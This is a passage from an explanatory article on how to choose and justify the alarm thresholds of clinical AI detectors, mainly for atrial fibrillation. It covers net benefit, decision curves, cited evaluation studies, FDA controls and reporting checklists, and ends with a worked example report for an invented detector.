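At a threshold probability of 20%, the original threshold is better by the equivalent of finding about 27 more people with AF per 1,000 with no extra false alarms, or avoiding 107 false alarms per 1,000 without missing anyone else. At 2%, the lower threshold is better by the equivalent of finding about 4 more people with AF per 1,000, or avoiding 208 false alarms.

### Decision curves

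A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold probability, with one line for flagging everyone and another for flagging nobody. A detector is worth using only where its curve lies above both lines. For the invented detector, the highest line changes three times:

| Cost ratio | Threshold probability | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Above 67% | Flag nobody |
| 0.5 to 19 | 4.9% to 67% | Original threshold |
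| 19 to 240 | 0.4% to 4.9% | Lower threshold |
| Above 240 | Below 0.4% | Flag everyone |

An insurer with a ratio of 5 and a cardiologist with a ratio of 15 could therefore agree on the original threshold even though they weigh the harms differently.

A model with a high area under the ROC curve may be only slightly better than flagging everyone. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women, and its area under the curve was 0.91. At a threshold of 10%, it missed 20 of 434 cancers and spared 296 women with benign tumours from advanced surgery. If one missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary operations, sparing those 296 women offsets 33 missed cancers. The model's net advantage over operating on everyone was therefore equivalent to avoiding only about 14 missed cancers per 1,000 women.

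Decision curves also assume calibrated scores, because they use the threshold probability directly as the cut-off on the model's score, as Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*. They suggest adding a second curve that shows the net benefit at the best available cut-off. The gap between the two curves is the net benefit that recalibration could recover. This limitation matters less for a device with one fixed operating point, because its counts of correct flags and false alarms already include the effect of poor calibration.

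When two net benefit curves cross, Millard and colleagues and *The continuous net benefit* (2024) both warn against averaging each one and choosing the higher average. Net benefit gives every correct flag a value of 1, whatever the threshold probability. A plain average would therefore value detecting AF equally in all patients, although detection is worth more to those with a high risk of stroke than to those with a low risk.

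A curve also applies only at the prevalence of the group tested. If 1% of people had AF instead of 10%, the order in the first table would reverse at a threshold probability of 2%, and the original threshold would have the higher net benefit (8.0 per 1,000 against 5.7).

Researchers disagree about how to treat uncertainty. *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA* (2023) recommends considering more data before changing practice if a new strategy has a high probability of doing worse than the current one. Van Calster and colleagues argue that confidence intervals for net benefit contradict the principles of decision analysis, under which the best choice today is the option with the highest expected benefit. These positions are compatible because uncertainty matters for deciding whether to run another study even when it doesn't change today's choice.

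### The 2025 guidance on performance measures

Van Calster and colleagues assess 32 performance measures by two criteria in *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025), the final version of their guidance. A measure should be "proper", meaning that incorrect probabilities cannot score better on average than the correct ones. It should also either describe statistical performance alone or weigh false positives and false negatives by their harm. Seventeen measures meet both criteria, and only the F1 score meets neither.

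F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and PPV. It does not count the people a model correctly leaves unflagged, and its value changes if the tester swaps the labels "disease" and "no disease".

ADNEX shows what goes wrong with an improper measure. The model underestimated risk in the 894 women, so the researchers corrected its probabilities. With the threshold still at 10%, the corrected model flagged more women.

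| Measure at the 10% threshold | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95.4% | 98.4% |
| Specificity | 64.3% | 41.5% |
| Accuracy | 79.4% | 69.1% |
| F1 score | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |

Anyone judging by accuracy or F1 would have kept the wrong probabilities. Net benefit barely changed, because the extra cancers found roughly offset the extra operations when one cancer found was counted as worth nine extra operations.

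The guidance lists four essentials: the area under the ROC curve, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities in people with and without the disease. It treats sensitivity and specificity as optional descriptive measures, acceptable only if authors report both.

That ranking suits a model that gives a doctor a probability. It suits an AED or a watch less well, because an outside tester who sees only yes or no cannot draw a calibration plot. Sensitivity and specificity also let a clinic calculate net benefit for its own prevalence, at least if its patients resemble those in the study:

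Net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) ÷ *r*

For such devices, the pair belongs among the essentials.

### Averaging over prevalences or costs

Flores and colleagues propose a way to evaluate a model when nobody knows exactly where it will run. They fix the cost ratio, ask experts for the lowest and highest plausible prevalence, and average net benefit over that range. The average gives equal weight to equal proportional steps in the odds of disease, so the range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 counts about as much as the range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

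Their formula assumes that the software adjusts its scores to each prevalence. For a device that cannot, such as the invented detector, two thresholds can have nearly the same average but perform differently at particular prevalences. With a cost ratio of 49 and prevalences from 1% to 10%, the original threshold averages 34.8 per 1,000 and the lower one 34.6, yet the original is clearly better at 1% and the lower one at 10%. The average may help a maker who has to ship one threshold everywhere, but a clinic that knows its own prevalence should use that prevalence instead.

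A companion paper, *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025), keeps the prevalence fixed and instead averages over how harmful a false alarm is relative to a miss. It replaces net benefit with a measure of average harm that counts a false alarm as *c* and a miss as 1 − *c*, where *c* is the threshold probability, so both weights change with the threshold.

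Their example concerns tamoxifen, a drug that lowers the risk of breast cancer. Published thresholds for offering it include risks of 1.66%, 2% and 3%. The researchers trained one model to be most accurate around 2%. Over all possible thresholds, that model had the highest error of the four compared (a Brier score of 0.0415, against 0.0263 for the others), but between 1.66% and 3% its average harm was about 18% lower than theirs.

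The method assumes that the direct burden of a flag is the same whether or not the person has the disease. That is reasonable for a patch test for AF, but not for anticoagulants, which are given only if the test confirms AF. Choosing the range of ratios also still requires judgement. Practice is far from either proposal. The same paper used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them.

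### Targets fixed in advance

Many developers avoid the question of harm by fixing one rate and accepting whatever the other rate is, as the AED performance goals do in part. Van Calster and colleagues object that requiring "at least 90% sensitivity" has no basis in decision analysis, though it sounds reasonable. At 90% sensitivity, the invented detector gives 45 false alarms for 90 correct flags. A poorer detector with 50% specificity would give 450 for the same 90, and both would meet the target.

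Wang, Haverkamp and Strodthoff (2025), in *Multi-Window Temporal Analysis for Enhanced Arrhythmia Classification*, compared neural networks for detecting AF at a target sensitivity of 90%. One network classified each 30-second window of ECG separately, and the other read 30 consecutive windows together. On recordings from a collection of 11,000 patients, specificity was 90.3% for the first and 98.7% for the second. Over a full day without AF, the first would falsely flag about 280 windows and the second about 38.

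Fixing one rate makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't justify setting a device to 90%. Wang and colleagues chose 90% because it matched the performance of wearables cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One of the two studies they cite for this is the Apple Heart Study, which could not measure sensitivity.

Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) used a specificity target in *CardioLoom*, where they trained a network to detect 89 heart conditions from an ECG. One was cardiac amyloidosis, a rare disease in which protein deposits stiffen the heart. They set the threshold for this condition to reach 99% specificity on validation patients, and it reached 98.9% on test patients from the same hospital.

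At that threshold, the network detected 57 of the 115 ECGs from people with amyloidosis and gave 1,220 false alarms. The PPV was 4.5%, and the hospital would have to screen about 1,900 ECGs for each positive one detected. Even with a specificity of 99%, using this threshold makes sense only if detecting one such ECG is worth about 21 false alarms. The 115 ECGs came from only 11 patients, so the interval for sensitivity is wide, from 22% to 75%.

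### Why the achieved rates drift from the target

In a separate analysis, Yu and colleagues chose a threshold for detecting weakly pumping hearts at their own Shanghai hospital, then applied it unchanged at two others to test how well it worked there.

| Hospital | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhongshan, Shanghai (own) | not given here | 68.2% | 98.7% |
| Shanghai Tenth People's | 1.8% | 49.8% | 99.6% |
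| Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 10.3% | 43.9% | 98.4% |

At the second Shanghai hospital, sensitivity fell and specificity rose, as happens when scores are lower and the operating point moves along the ROC curve. A lower threshold might correct that. In Boston both rates fell, so the network separated patients less well there, and no threshold could restore both rates.

Specificity stayed close to its original value everywhere, but the balance between misses and false alarms changed. Per 1,000 ECGs, the detector would produce about 58 misses and 14 false alarms in Boston, compared with 9 misses and 4 false alarms at the second Shanghai hospital. Because prevalence is higher in Boston, the threshold should be lower there unless a miss does less harm.

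Chance alone can also change the rates. Developers who try many thresholds and keep the one that just meets the target tend to pick one that did well on those patients partly by chance, so later results fall below the target more often than above it.

Signal quality also matters. Bench recalibrated an AF network's scores, cutting the average calibration error from 8.7 to 5.9 percentage points, but the scores became unreliable again on noisier signals. El-Medany and colleagues add that a successful test on outside data doesn't guarantee the same performance after a firmware update or on the next generation of hardware.

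### What regulators and reporting rules require

When the FDA authorised the Apple Watch's ECG app and pulse alert in 2018, it created one device class for ECG software sold without a prescription and another for pulse software. Products in both classes must meet "special controls", including clinical testing under the expected conditions of use. Makers of ECG software must report sensitivity and either specificity or PPV. Makers in both classes must show that users understand the result and know when to seek care.

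The FDA's controls set no minimum sensitivity or specificity and do not require manufacturers to explain the balance they chose. The FDA did consider both types of error when it created the device classes, because a missed arrhythmia may delay treatment and a false alarm may lead to unnecessary procedures.

Later products usually reach the market by showing substantial equivalence to an earlier one, so their justification rests largely on precedent. Sollee and colleagues list seven earlier FDA clearances for AF detectors, with specificities from 94.6% to 100%. Among 1,000 people without AF, the lowest specificity would produce 54 false alarms and the highest would produce none.

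The list also shows that clearance figures can leave out unreadable recordings. The sensitivity of 96.3% and specificity of 100% for the Withings Scan Monitor match those that Campo and colleagues obtained by excluding inconclusive results.

Technical standards mostly govern testing methods. IEC 60601-2-47, for portable ECG recorders, and EC57, from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), cover which test recordings to use, how to match a detector's output to the experts' labels, and which statistics to disclose. Neither sets a minimum sensitivity for AF, although the defibrillator standard does contain minimum rates.

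Only the reporting rules for research papers call for authors to justify the operating point. STARD is a checklist for diagnostic accuracy studies, and STARD-AI (2025) extends it to AI. Under STARD, authors should explain why they chose each cut-off and state whether they chose it in advance. Under TRIPOD+AI (2024), the equivalent for prediction models, they should explain how they identified their thresholds and why. Millard and colleagues note that TRIPOD+AI also refers to decision curve analysis.

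However, any stated reason would satisfy both checklists, even "We maximised Youden's index", and authors have to follow the checklists only if their journals enforce them. None of these rules requires anyone to state how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss.

*Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* describes an American health system whose committee tests software on local data and considers the alarm rate and the number of work-ups per case detected, as well as sensitivity and specificity. But the committee does not necessarily review FDA-approved devices that the hospital cannot modify, which would include most arrhythmia detectors.

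### A worked report

The table shows what a maker could publish for the invented AF detector. All the figures are hypothetical.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended use | One 30-second ECG for adults whom a doctor has referred for palpitations. Expected prevalence of AF: 10% (plausible range 5% to 12%). |
| Action after a flag | A cardiologist reads the ECG within two days and orders a patch test if it is unclear. Nobody starts treatment on the flag alone. |
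| Action without a flag | People whose symptoms continue get a patch test. |
| Cost ratio | A panel of patients, cardiologists and payers accepts 5 to 15 false alarms to find one more case (threshold probability 6% to 17%). |
| Choice of threshold | Developers fixed it on separate patients before the test. |
| Results per 1,000 people | 90 correct flags, 45 false alarms, 10 misses, 855 correctly unflagged. |
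| Unreadable recordings | 25 more people, 4 of them with AF. Counting all 25 as errors gives a sensitivity of 86.5% and a specificity of 92.8%. |
| Net benefit per 1,000 | 81 at a ratio of 5 and 87 at a ratio of 15. |
| Alternatives | Lower threshold: 61 and 85. Flagging everyone: −80 and 40. |
| Results by group | Under 75: 38 of 40 AF cases found, 20 false alarms among 560 others. Aged 75 or over: 52 of 60 found, 25 false alarms among 340 others. |

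The rows on cost ratio, net benefit and alternatives justify the chosen threshold. It is better than the lower one for every ratio the panel accepts, across the stated range of prevalence. A reader who puts the ratio at 30 can see from the same counts that the lower threshold would be better at the expected prevalence. The rows on what happens after each result matter because the harms depend on those next steps. If doctors began prescribing anticoagulants on a flag alone, the panel's range would no longer apply.

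The results by group need confidence intervals, since 38 of 40 and 52 of 60 could easily differ by chance. Makers should also recalculate PPV for the arrhythmia's prevalence among the people who will use the device. Sollee and colleagues reported a PPV of 98.0% for FibriCheck in their study, where 26% of recordings showed AF, and 90.1% when they recalculated it for a prevalence of 6%. The technician's check added false alarms, which lowered PPV at 6% prevalence to 82.9%.

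After release, the maker can easily track the number of flags per 1,000 people and the share that doctors confirm. If flags rise while the share confirmed falls, that suggests more false alarms. Misses are harder to track because nobody reviews unflagged recordings unless the maker arranges it. In the example, about 1.2% of unflagged people have AF, so a random sample of 300 unflagged people would contain three or four with AF. If the number of misses doubled, the sample would contain about seven, but chance could also produce that number. A sample of 1,500 would contain about 17 normally and 35 after a doubling, which is a large enough difference to detect the change.

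The report should state in advance what change would trigger a review and who may alter the threshold. US law allows the FDA to authorise a plan for future software changes when it authorises the device, and such a plan could cover threshold updates.

Stable error rates don't guarantee that a device helps patients. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a prediction model can perform well after release and still harm people through self-fulfilling prophecies. If software predicts that a patient will do badly, doctors may withhold treatment, and the poor outcome then makes the prediction look correct. This risk is greater for software that predicts future strokes or deaths than for an AF detector, which reads a rhythm that is already present. Makers of predictive software therefore also need to monitor treatment decisions and patients' health.
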